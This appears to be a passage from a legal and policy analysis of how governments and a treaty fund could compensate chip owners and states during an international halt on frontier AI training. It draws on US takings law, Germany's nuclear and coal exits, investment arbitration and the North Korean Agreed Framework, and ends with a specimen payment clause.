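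Destroying chips leaves the owner with only scrap. Courts treat a regulation that removes "all economically beneficial use" of property as a taking without further analysis, which lawyers call the total wipeout rule. But when the Supreme Court set out this rule for land in 1992, it warned that owners of movable goods should expect new regulations to make some of those goods worthless. Judges disagree about whether the rule applies to property other than land. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which Musser describes, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority applied the total wipeout rule to the companies' trade secrets. The other thought the rule covered only land, but found a taking on different grounds.

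In 2020, another appeals court upheld a Maryland ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Owners had to destroy or otherwise get rid of them without payment. The court reasoned that the state had not taken the devices for itself or given them to anyone else. On that reasoning, a company that had to destroy its chips might get nothing, although a court may hesitate to apply the same reasoning to a $3 billion cluster.

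### Losses that fall short of a wipeout

Courts would judge most claims over a training ban by the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about the city's refusal to allow an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembles a classic seizure. Musser notes that the meaning of the last factor is often mysterious.

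The railway lost that case, partly because it could go on using the station as it had for 65 years. A developer that is still allowed to run its existing models is in a similar position. The size of the loss is unlikely to help it either. The hypothetical developer's chips lost 30 percent of their value, and in 1915 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owner of a Los Angeles brickyard whose land had fallen much further, from $800,000 to $60,000.

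Companies could argue that they bought their chips on the reasonable assumption that training would remain legal. Monsanto won with a similar argument for the years when the pesticide law guaranteed that its data would be kept secret. No American law guarantees that companies may train ever larger models, and several developers have publicly warned that their own technology might need a pause. A signed standby agreement would further weaken the argument for anyone who bought chips afterwards, though the Supreme Court has said that buying after a rule takes effect does not automatically defeat a claim.

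The length of the halt could matter more. In 2002 the Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. A cluster of chips would not regain its value, and might use up most of its working life in 32 months, so its owner could argue that a temporary halt had permanently destroyed part of its property. The owner would still have to subtract from its claimed loss what the chips had earned from running permitted models.

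If a government made owners move their chips but did not seize them, a claim for compensation would probably fail the same test unless the chips were much less useful at the new site. Even if a court did not apply the total wipeout rule to destroyed chips, their owner would still have a strong argument under *Penn Central*, because the loss is total and chips have many safe uses.

### Emergencies and public safety

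The government can sometimes destroy property without paying for it. In December 1941, American troops blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The Army paid the companies for fuel and vehicles, but in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court refused them compensation for the terminals. In 1928, the Court had let Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees without paying for them because they carried a disease that was killing apple orchards. Musser adds that states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property when protecting public health.

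Such cases would help a government that had to destroy chips within days to stop an imminent forbidden training run, but would help less if the chips sat in a monitored building and posed no immediate danger. A government that had prepared for a halt for ten years would also find it hard to argue that it had no time to arrange payment. For a training ban, it would more likely rely on the older rule from the Kansas brewery case, that a state need not pay for forbidding a harmful use.

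It is unclear whether a government that acts on national security grounds must still compensate companies. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum on banning TikTok, explains that companies have challenged export bans on software on free speech and due process grounds but not under the Takings Clause, so there is little case law on compensation.

Under these rules, a government would probably owe nothing for a training ban, which causes the largest losses. It would owe full value for chips it seized for its own use, but possibly nothing if it destroyed the same chips as dangerous. To save money, it might therefore destroy hardware that could have run medical models or provided computing time for poorer countries. A standby agreement could prevent this by setting the same price per chip whether the government uses the chips or destroys them.

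### A procedure for making claims

Musser recommends that AI laws give companies a way to claim compensation without suing in federal court. Musser's article is about rules that force developers to disclose information, but the advice applies at least as well to a halt. In *Philip Morris*, the appeals court struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it contained no means of paying the tobacco companies. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which pesticide companies had to use arbitration overseen by the Environmental Protection Agency and could go to court only as a last resort. Musser concludes that if a law includes such a procedure, a court is unlikely to strike it down as a taking or to change the amount an arbitrator sets.

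The Tucker Act already lets owners sue the United States for compensation, which would give a federal halt law some protection from being blocked in court. Judges usually see no reason to block a federal measure if they can order payment later. State laws lack this protection. Even under a federal law, thousands of claims in the ordinary courts would take years, and judges might value chips differently.

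The American law that carries out the treaty could include an arbitration clause that sets a deadline for claims, lists the records needed to prove them and applies the treaty's price per chip. The clause should also deduct anything a company has already received. If the fund had paid a developer $500 million and a court later decided that the government owed it $900 million, the government would pay only $400 million. Congress could not cap compensation at the treaty price, because the Constitution guarantees "just compensation" and judges have the final say on what that means. But most companies would probably accept a reasonable sum soon after the halt rather than hold out for a larger one they might never receive.

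### What the American bills of 2026 offer

The bills before Congress contain no such procedure. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed legislation that met a list of conditions. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts if they have very dense power supply or liquid cooling. It does not mention compensation. The conditions for ending the moratorium include ensuring that AI companies share their wealth with the American people and that new data centres receive no government subsidy.

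Owners of finished data centres could keep running them, so they would have little to claim. A company with a half-built site would have a better case, because the bill would also stop construction already under way and sets no date for it to resume. Developers have begun to make this kind of argument against local restrictions. National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) reports on a federal lawsuit, including a $100 million takings claim, over a building moratorium in Hill County, Texas.

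Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes prison terms of up to 20 years, a "corporate death penalty" and the supervised destruction of superintelligent systems, but does not mention compensation. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements.

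This bill could give companies much stronger compensation claims than a limit on new training would. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would ban even possessing a system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do this. A company that had to delete a model it was already selling would lose the model's entire value, and could cite *Monsanto* and the total wipeout rule. The government would answer that the model was too dangerous for anyone to own. The courts may never have to decide, because the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

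A third Sanders bill would change who owns AI companies but would not stop anyone from training. It would impose a 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, calls this an obvious taking because the government would confiscate shares and the control that comes with them. That argument may well be right about the shares, but it does not apply to a halt, because shareholders would keep everything they owned. The post also accepts that restricting dangerous uses of AI can be legitimate.

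### Germany's nuclear exit and ten years of litigation

Germany has ended two industries by law in recent years and compensated the owners in very different ways. In 2002 it limited how much more electricity each nuclear power station could produce before closing. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the stations' lives by an average of twelve years. In summer 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022. It offered the owners no compensation.

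E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The press estimated the industry's possible claims at about €19 billion. In December 2016 the court upheld most of the law. It ruled that closing the stations was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired them, and that the companies had no right to keep the extra operating years politicians had recently given them. But parliament had to compensate for two narrower losses. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all the electricity allowances they had held since 2002, and some owners had invested in their stations between October 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension.

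Parliament amended the law in 2018, but before receiving compensation the companies would have had to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors, without knowing what terms they had to accept. Vattenfall sued again, and in 2020 the court ruled that the amendment had never properly taken effect and would have been inadequate even if it had.

Because Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state, it could also use the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Its German rivals could not. Vattenfall brought an arbitration claim for €4.7 billion under the treaty in 2012, and the case was still open in March 2021, when the German government and the companies settled all their disputes for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, and the companies dropped their lawsuits and the arbitration.

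The settlement came ten years after the decision and was worth about an eighth of the press estimate. Eight reactors stayed shut throughout, so the dispute over money did not delay their closure. In that sense, stopping first and paying later worked for Germany. The owners were ordinary companies under German law and could trust the courts to hear them eventually, whereas a state that stopped training would have no such court.

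In the 2016 ruling, the court also protected spending that relied on a specific government decision, but not the profits that the decision had made possible. Under similar reasoning, a government that urged companies to build data centres and then halted training a few months later might owe them for the construction, though not for the models they never trained.

### Germany's coal exit and payment by agreement

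For coal, the government negotiated first. In January 2019, a commission of industry, unions, environmental groups and affected regions proposed that Germany stop burning coal by 2038 and compensate the owners. A law followed in 2020. The two main producers of lignite, a soft brown coal, were to receive €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. The companies signed a contract with the government in February 2021 and gave up their right to sue, including through international arbitration.

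The government used auctions for hard-coal stations, which had many owners. Each owner named the payment it wanted for closing, and the lowest bids won, after an adjustment for how much carbon dioxide each closure would save. The maximum price fell over time, and owners who waited too long risked being ordered to close without payment. In the first auction, in 2020, the government paid €317 million to close about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. The average price was roughly €66,000 per megawatt, against a maximum of €165,000. One winning bid was for a Hamburg power station that Vattenfall had opened only five years earlier.

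An auction discourages owners from exaggerating losses that only they can see, because an owner who asks for too much may lose the payment to a lower bidder. A halt agreement could use one to buy chips from hundreds of small and medium-sized owners. An auction would not work for the few leading developers, because the halt requires all of them to stop, so none would risk being underbid.

The lignite payments drew more criticism. Opponents argued that the rising price of carbon permits would have closed many of the plants anyway. In 2022 RWE agreed to leave lignite in 2030, eight years early, without asking for more money, which suggests that those eight years of production were not worth much to it. The European Commission also had to review the payments under EU state aid rules, which limit government support for companies. It opened an investigation in March 2021 because it doubted that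 the owners would lose as much profit, or as far into the future, as the payments assumed. It approved RWE's share only in December 2023.

In 2024 the government and the Commission worked out a compromise that would guarantee LEAG €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring its mines and supporting its workers. LEAG would get up to €550 million more only if later market data showed that its plants would otherwise have kept running at a profit. A halt fund could likewise pay for hardware at once and delay any payment for lost profit until there is more evidence, though data from a market without new models would be of little use in estimating what those models might have earned.

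| | Nuclear exit | Lignite exit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to close | 2011 | 2020 |
| Settlement with the owners | 2021 | 2021 |
| Amount | About €2.43 billion | €4.35 billion |
| How the amount arose | Court rulings, then a settlement | Negotiation before most closures |
| Main losses covered | Unused allowances and wasted investment | Mine restoration, workers and lost profit |

The totals do not show which method costs more, because the plants and the losses were different. But the nuclear owners had to win in court to be paid, so they received money only for losses that the judges recognised. The coal owners could bargain over everything, and the government was willing to pay to avoid a legal dispute. The Netherlands was harsher, with a 2019 law that banned coal power from 2030 and gave most owners a transition period instead of money. RWE, which had a nearly new plant there, sought about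 €1.4 billion in arbitration. A Dutch court ruled in 2022 that the ban had been foreseeable and that the owners had enough time to adjust.

Governments could not give companies ten years' notice of a halt to AI training. Companies would know from a standby agreement that a halt might come, but not when, and a court that followed the Dutch reasoning might give that warning less weight than a fixed date.

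European governments would also face state aid rules if they compensated ASML or a developer such as France's Mistral. Court-ordered damages do not normally count as state aid, but a negotiated payment can. Asking the Commission to approve a pre-agreed formula before activation would be sensible, because an investigation as long as RWE's would exceed the useful life of many of the chips.

### Claims by foreign investors

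Many investment and trade treaties allow a foreign company to bring a claim against the state where it has invested to a panel of arbitrators instead of that state's courts. The company can claim that the state expropriated its investment or treated it unfairly, for example by breaking a promise the company relied on. The United States has no such treaty with China, but it has one with South Korea. The South Korean company SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package memory for AI chips. If an American order under the halt stopped that plant, SK Hynix could try to bring a claim.

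It would have a difficult case, because the US–South Korea trade agreement obliges arbitrators to accept a government's claim that a measure protects its essential security. Many older treaties give governments less protection, and companies can sometimes choose among treaties by placing a subsidiary in the right country. Philip Morris tried this when it moved the ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong and then challenged Australia's plain cigarette packaging. In 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the case because the company had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable. A data-centre owner that waited to reorganise until activation looked likely would run the same risk.

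Arbitrators often accept regulation that protects the public. Philip Morris also challenged Uruguay's tobacco rules, which included health warnings over 80 percent of each pack, and lost in 2016. But arbitrators have sometimes been much more willing than American courts to compensate lost profit. Italy banned oil drilling near its coast and refused the British company Rockhopper permission to develop a field there. In 2022 a panel awarded Rockhopper €190 million, several times what it had spent, although the field had never gone into production. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a defect in how the first was formed, not because the sum was too high. An untrained model is more like that oil field than a closed power station, because it has not yet produced anything.

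The states that join a halt can change the investment treaties between them, so the halt treaty could bar their investors from taking other member states to arbitration over measures that carry it out. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, already lets its members block investors' claims against tobacco controls. In 2020, 23 EU states went further and ended the investment treaties they had with one another.

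Leaving a treaty without the other members' agreement is less effective. Italy had left the Energy Charter Treaty before Rockhopper brought its claim, but the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years after a member withdraws. States in a halt would therefore need to agree with each other that such "sunset" clauses no longer apply. They could not remove the rights of investors from countries outside the agreement. If a Gulf state stayed out, its investors could still bring claims under its treaties against any member where they owned data centres.

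Excluding every claim might make investors' home governments less willing to sign. The treaty could instead send the claims to a single tribunal with its own rules. The tribunal created by the 1981 hostage agreement handled American claims against Iran this way. It could pay awards from a $1 billion account of Iranian money, and over the years it awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. A halt tribunal could apply the treaty's price per chip to both foreign and domestic owners and require anyone who accepted payment to give up other claims. Foreign companies would lose the chance of an award as large as Rockhopper's, but they would know roughly how much they would receive.

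### China's companies and the Chinese state

China's constitution also provides for compensation when the state takes private property, and its law on foreign investment promises foreign owners "fair and reasonable" payment. But Chinese courts cannot strike down national legislation, and a company would be unwise to sue over a policy that the Communist Party leadership adopted for national security reasons. In 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Investors in the largest firms lost most of their money, and the state did not compensate them.

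Compensating the Chinese state for a data centre it owns only moves money between public accounts. Many leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private, but the government has other ways to keep them cooperative, such as state contracts, cheap loans and permission to keep selling their existing models. It could probably order them to stop training without agreeing on compensation first.

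If a treaty fund reimbursed each government for what its own law obliged it to pay, it could pay different amounts for the same hardware. Suppose the United States and China each seized chips worth $5 billion, and American courts awarded the owners the full amount while Chinese owners received $1 billion. The fund would then pay the United States five times as much as China. China would surely object, and both governments would have a reason to pass generous compensation laws at the fund's expense. A fixed price per chip would avoid this by giving each government the same amount for the same equipment. Each government would then have to deal with its own companies, as China did when the ozone fund paid it to close its CFC plants.

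## Securing the payments and revising them

A fixed price per chip determines how much a fund owes each government, but a government that stops training still has to trust that it will be paid. The payers, meanwhile, worry that a state will take their money and then resume training. Paying everything at activation would protect the state but expose the payers, and paying everything at the end would do the reverse.

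### Escrow, instalments, repayment and release

With escrow, the payers deposit money in advance with a neutral institution, which releases it once agreed conditions are met. A state that has stopped training then does not have to depend on a foreign parliament's next budget, and the payers know the money will stay in the account until inspectors confirm the halt. But escrow protects only money already in the account. Under the 1981 hostage agreement, Iran had to refill the account used to pay American claims whenever it fell below $500 million, and in the 1990s it left the balance below that level for years.

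Paying in instalments, or tranches, limits what each side can lose. If a fund owes a state $12 billion a year and pays it all in January, and the state resumes training in February, the state has $11 billion it did not earn. If the fund pays monthly, after each inspection, neither side risks much more than $1 billion at a time. The state may still gain more than the fund by breaking the agreement, because resuming training could give it a model worth far more than the $1 billion the fund would save by skipping an instalment.

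A treaty can also require a state that resumes training to return what it has received. No court could collect that money from the United States or China, so the rule works only if the fund still holds something the state wants. The fund could withhold a fifth of every instalment, for example, and pay it out when the halt ends.

A halt treaty should state that late payment never permits a state to resume training. A right to resume would be the strongest protection for a state that stops, and a harsher version of the relief that Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries. But it could allow a budget dispute in one capital to lead to catastrophe, and a payer that had tired of the halt could end it by withholding its contribution. The treaty has to address this explicitly because, unless a treaty provides otherwise, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can let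 a state suspend it towards another that has seriously breached it. An unpaid state could instead draw on a reserve and collect interest, and the other members could impose trade penalties on the late payer.

### When a state could break any promise

Governments can also make their promises more believable by building a record of keeping smaller ones, letting outsiders verify both the payments and the halt, and asking their legislatures to ratify the treaty. They can start with steps that either side can undo. For example, a state might stop training but keep its engineers and data centres together so that it could restart if the payers cheated. However, this would also allow the state to break the treaty quickly.

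All these methods work only if a state suffers when it breaks its word. But a state with a decisive lead in AI might no longer care about sanctions, forfeited deposits or a bad reputation. Other states that expected this might refuse an agreement today even if everyone would gain from it. A halt only postpones this danger, so compensation due after the halt is the least secure. A state that distrusts the leader should therefore ask to be paid during the halt.

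### Oil and reactors for a nuclear freeze

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for compensation delivered in instalments. It stopped its one working plutonium reactor, the construction of two larger ones and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, the first by a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it had given up. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to deliver the reactors and the oil.

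The schedule tied construction of the new reactors to steps by North Korea. North Korea had to admit full inspections once much of the first reactor was built, but before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would start dismantling its old reactors when the first new one was finished, and finish dismantling them before the second was complete.

The oil was due by 21 October each year. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, recorded the deliveries:

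| Delivery year | Tonnes | Cost | Completed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4 million | October 1996 |
| 1997 | 500,327 | $65.0 million | January 1998 |
| 1998 | 499,910 | $48.7 million | February 1999 |

North Korea got essentially all the oil, but three or four months late in two of the three years. KEDO relied on voluntary contributions and by May 1997 owed banks and oil suppliers about $46 million. It delivered nothing in some months and then 103,500 tonnes in October 1996, more than North Korea's ports could easily handle. The unloading delays cost about $3 million. North Korea asked for a delivery schedule and received its first one in February 1999, with a warning that the dates depended on foreign legislatures.

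The US Congress was a particular problem. In October 1998, Carnegie Endowment (1998) reported that Congress was balking at $35 million for the oil. Congress then approved the full amount in a $500 billion spending bill but attached new conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. If such a small sum could cause a political dispute every year, a halt fund that needed billions from Congress would be in constant danger. A reserve covering at least a year of payments would give the recipients some protection.

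KEDO also had to make sure that North Korea used the oil for heat and electricity, as agreed. It installed meters at seven plants, but they sometimes failed during power cuts, and nobody monitored the oil in storage. American officials thought North Korea might have diverted about 5 percent of the oil. A fund that paid in computing time would face a similar problem if the recipient could resell that time.

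### Who broke the Agreed Framework

In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil the next month. In December, North Korea announced that it would restart its plutonium facilities, citing the loss of the oil as a justification (Congressional Research Service, 2003), and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

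President George W. Bush's administration held that the United States had honored the agreement and that North Korea had violated both its spirit and its letter, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. Others point to late oil deliveries and even longer delays in building the reactors. KEDO poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002, and the reactor could not have run before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Some American officials also wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then the State Department's head of arms control, later wrote that the intelligence on North Korea's enrichment was the "hammer" he had been looking for.

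Lawrence argues in International Security (2020) that the reactors were more than a bribe. Coal or oil plants would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to North Korea's grid, but they would have left North Korea with no way to hold the Americans to their promises once it had given up its plutonium. Reactors that cost billions and needed foreign fuel and expertise for decades would have given both sides a lasting reason to cooperate. In Lawrence's account, the plan was weak because the United States left most of the cost to South Korea and Japan, so a new president could abandon it with little loss.

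These explanations are compatible. The secret enrichment was a serious breach and the reactors were years late, so each side could treat the other's failures as proof of bad faith. The oil deliveries are harder to blame for the collapse, since North Korea usually got the full amount eventually.

The deal still achieved a lot for its price. Oil deliveries had cost $222 million by July 1999, and the plutonium freeze lasted eight years. Lawrence calculates that by the end North Korea had lost more than 98 percent of the plutonium capacity it had been building, because the two unfinished reactors had fallen into ruin. An AI halt would not do such permanent damage. Idle chips also lose their value, but a state can buy new ones and start training within days.

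KEDO may have made things worse by stopping all the oil over this breach, a uranium programme that the freeze had not covered. That removed one of North Korea's main reasons to keep its plutonium frozen. Similarly, if a fund in a halt cut off all compensation because inspectors found one small illegal cluster, the state might stop cooperating at its large clusters. A schedule of partial reductions would be safer.

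Repayment also failed. When KEDO ended the reactor project in 2006, it said that it "requires payment" from North Korea for its losses, according to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*. The project had cost $1.56 billion, mostly South Korean money. North Korea kept about $44.5 million of equipment at the site, and the accounts remain unsettled, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) notes that nearly all the construction money had gone to factories in South Korea and Japan. Paying suppliers directly prevented North Korea from taking the cash, but it also left the country with two reactors that never produced electricity.

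### A formula that released money in a pandemic

KEDO had to find the money every year, whereas the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility raised most of its money beforehand and released it according to a written formula. The bank set up the facility after donors responded too slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover with insurers. The bonds paid investors 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a standard interest rate, depending on the risk, but investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions.

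The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases;
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an outside firm.

China reported the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019, and the outside firm announced on 17 April 2020 that the outbreak met every condition. Ten days later, the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 poor countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The total was the maximum for a coronavirus, combining all $150 million of the riskier cover with a sixth of the $275 million of safer cover. The first payments arrived in mid-May, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank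 abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), and the last had arrived by the end of September.

Critics thought this far too slow and too small. Because of the 12-week wait and the growth calculation, no outbreak could produce a payment in less than 14 weeks. Meenan argues in *The future of pandemic financing* that the growth condition was so complicated that a slightly different sequence of reported cases might have prevented any payment. The formula had already failed to release insurance money for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that killed more than 2,000 people, because only four people died in neighbouring Uganda. A separate cash fund, which a committee could spend at its discretion, provided $61.4 million for that outbreak and an earlier one.

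The World Bank defended the facility by saying that the 64 countries got help early in their own epidemics, when the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases. It also pointed out that donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, much less than the facility paid out. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* replies that winning a lottery does not make the ticket a good investment, and that the World Bank could easily have carried this risk itself. But the paper defends automatic payment in principle. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund needed to know little more than the earthquake's magnitude, and it announced a payment within hours.

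The World Bank let its pandemic insurance cover expire in July 2020. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, conclude that a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. A halt could meet that standard more easily than an epidemic, because it is activated on a known date and no one needs to estimate a growth rate. They also warn that officials may decide differently about declaring an emergency if the declaration releases money. Similarly, states due to receive compensation might vote to activate a halt too readily, and states due to pay might resist too long. Keeping compensation below the real loss would remove the recipients' incentive to activate a halt too readily, but the paying states would still have a reason to resist.

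Insurance would also be expensive for an agreement that might go unused for years. The facility's donors paid about $36 million a year for $425 million of cover, or 8.4 percent. At that rate, $10 billion of cover would cost $8.4 billion over ten years. The parties would probably do better to put their own money in escrow, where it could earn interest and be returned to them if no halt took place.

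### Adjusting the payments

A price set before activation will drift away from the real loss, so the parties need a way to change it without reopening the whole agreement. They could index it to a published measure. The Agreed Framework did something similar by promising oil rather than money. KEDO's cost per tonne of oil fell from $136 in October 1996 to $86 in February 1999, then rose to $123 that August. A fixed $50 million a year would have bought about 368,000 tonnes at the highest of those prices and 581,000 at the lowest. KEDO bore these price changes instead of North Korea, but it had no matching income. By 2002 the oil cost more than $100 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

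The parties to a halt could adjust compensation using an index of rental prices for AI chips. If rents rise because customers want more computing time for existing models, chip owners lose less by not training, and the fund can pay them less. A company that controls much of the rental market could manipulate the price, so the index should average prices from many sellers over several months.

Scheduled reviews keep the parties from arguing about every change in the index. The parties could meet once a year and change the price only if the index has moved by more than, say, 25 percent. A claimant with a 24 percent change will then try to show 26. Adjusting the price only by the amount above the threshold would weaken this incentive, because going from 24 to 26 would change the price by just 1 percent.

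Interim payments allow compensation to continue during a dispute. If a state claims $50 million for a quarter and inspectors accept only $40 million, the fund can pay the $40 million at once and hold the other $10 million in escrow until arbitrators decide. Because the payers have already handed over the disputed money, they gain nothing by holding out for better terms as the states in Fearon's model do.

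How long the fund has to pay depends on how the halt ends. Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. If governments could not agree by then on the conditions for relaxing the cap, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The departing state would still be observing the halt during those four months, so it would be fair to pay for them, but only after the notice ends and inspectors have confirmed that the state did not train early.

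The revision rules might also make it harder for a state to leave the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, as Finke notes, a state generally cannot withdraw because of a fundamental change that the parties foresaw. If the treaty lists cheaper chips and better training methods as reasons to adjust the payments, a state can hardly claim later that the parties did not foresee them.

### A specimen clause

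The following clause combines these devices. Its base rate comes from the earlier example of a $30,000 chip that loses 30 percent of its value, or $9,000. That is $150 a month over a five-year working life.

1. *Rate.* During the halt, the Fund shall pay each state $150 a month for every listed chip that inspectors confirm is running no prohibited training. A chip qualifies if it had been in use for at least a year at activation. Payment ends when the chip is five years old.
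2. *Reserve.* The payers shall deposit twelve months of payments in escrow before activation and keep the reserve at that level throughout the halt.
3. *Instalments.* The Fund shall pay every three months, within 14 days of the inspectors' report. It shall keep back one fifth until the halt ends. If a state disputes the report, the Fund shall pay the undisputed part and hold the rest in escrow until arbitrators decide.
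4. *Breach.* A state that resumes prohibited training shall lose all money not yet paid and repay what it has received.
5. *Late payment.* Late payment shall not release any state from the halt. The Fund shall draw on the reserve, and members shall sell no AI chips to the late payer until it has paid with interest.
6. *Review.* Each year, the Fund shall compare the published rent for listed chips with the average for the halt's first three months. For every percentage point of change beyond 25, the base rate shall move by 1 percent in the opposite direction, but never below $100 or above $200.

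Suppose a state has 100,000 listed chips that are exactly one year old at activation. In a one-year halt, the fund owes the state $45 million a quarter, or $180 million in total. The fund pays $36 million after each quarter and the remaining $36 million at the end. The reserve covers the whole amount, so the state gets its money even if every payer defaults on the first day.

The payers have much weaker protection. If the state resumes training after ten months, it should return the $108 million it has received, but the fund can be sure only of keeping the $72 million it has not yet paid. The developer in the earlier example expected $5 billion from its next model, nearly 28 times the full year's compensation. The clause compensates for idle hardware, but inspections and the threat of sanctions would have to keep such a developer from training.

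The clause works less well over five years. Suppose rents barely change at the first review, are down 45 percent at the second and 70 percent at the third. The rate stays at $150 for two years, rises to $180 in the third and reaches its limit of $200 in the fourth. The state earns $180 million in each of the first two years, then $216 million and $240 million, a total of $816 million. Much of the increase would be unjustified, because old chips rent for less every year even without a halt. An index that always tracked one-year-old chips would correct for some of this aging effect, provided that companies were still buying new chips.

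If the payers stopped contributing after two years, the $180 million reserve in escrow would run out about ten months later. By the end of the fourth year, the state would be owed another $276 million but would still have to observe the halt. Sanctions on chip sales might persuade a small payer to resume contributing, but they would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

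In the fifth year all the listed chips are too old to qualify, so the fund owes nothing new. The state still has a reason to comply if the payers have kept up their contributions, because it will receive the 20% that the fund withheld, about $163 million, when the halt ends. But if governments then use Finke's two-year extension, the state will have gone three years without earning further compensation and will have to wait until the seventh year for the $163 million. The parties would need to agree on a new rate before the fourth year ends, while the state can still lose future payments by refusing.
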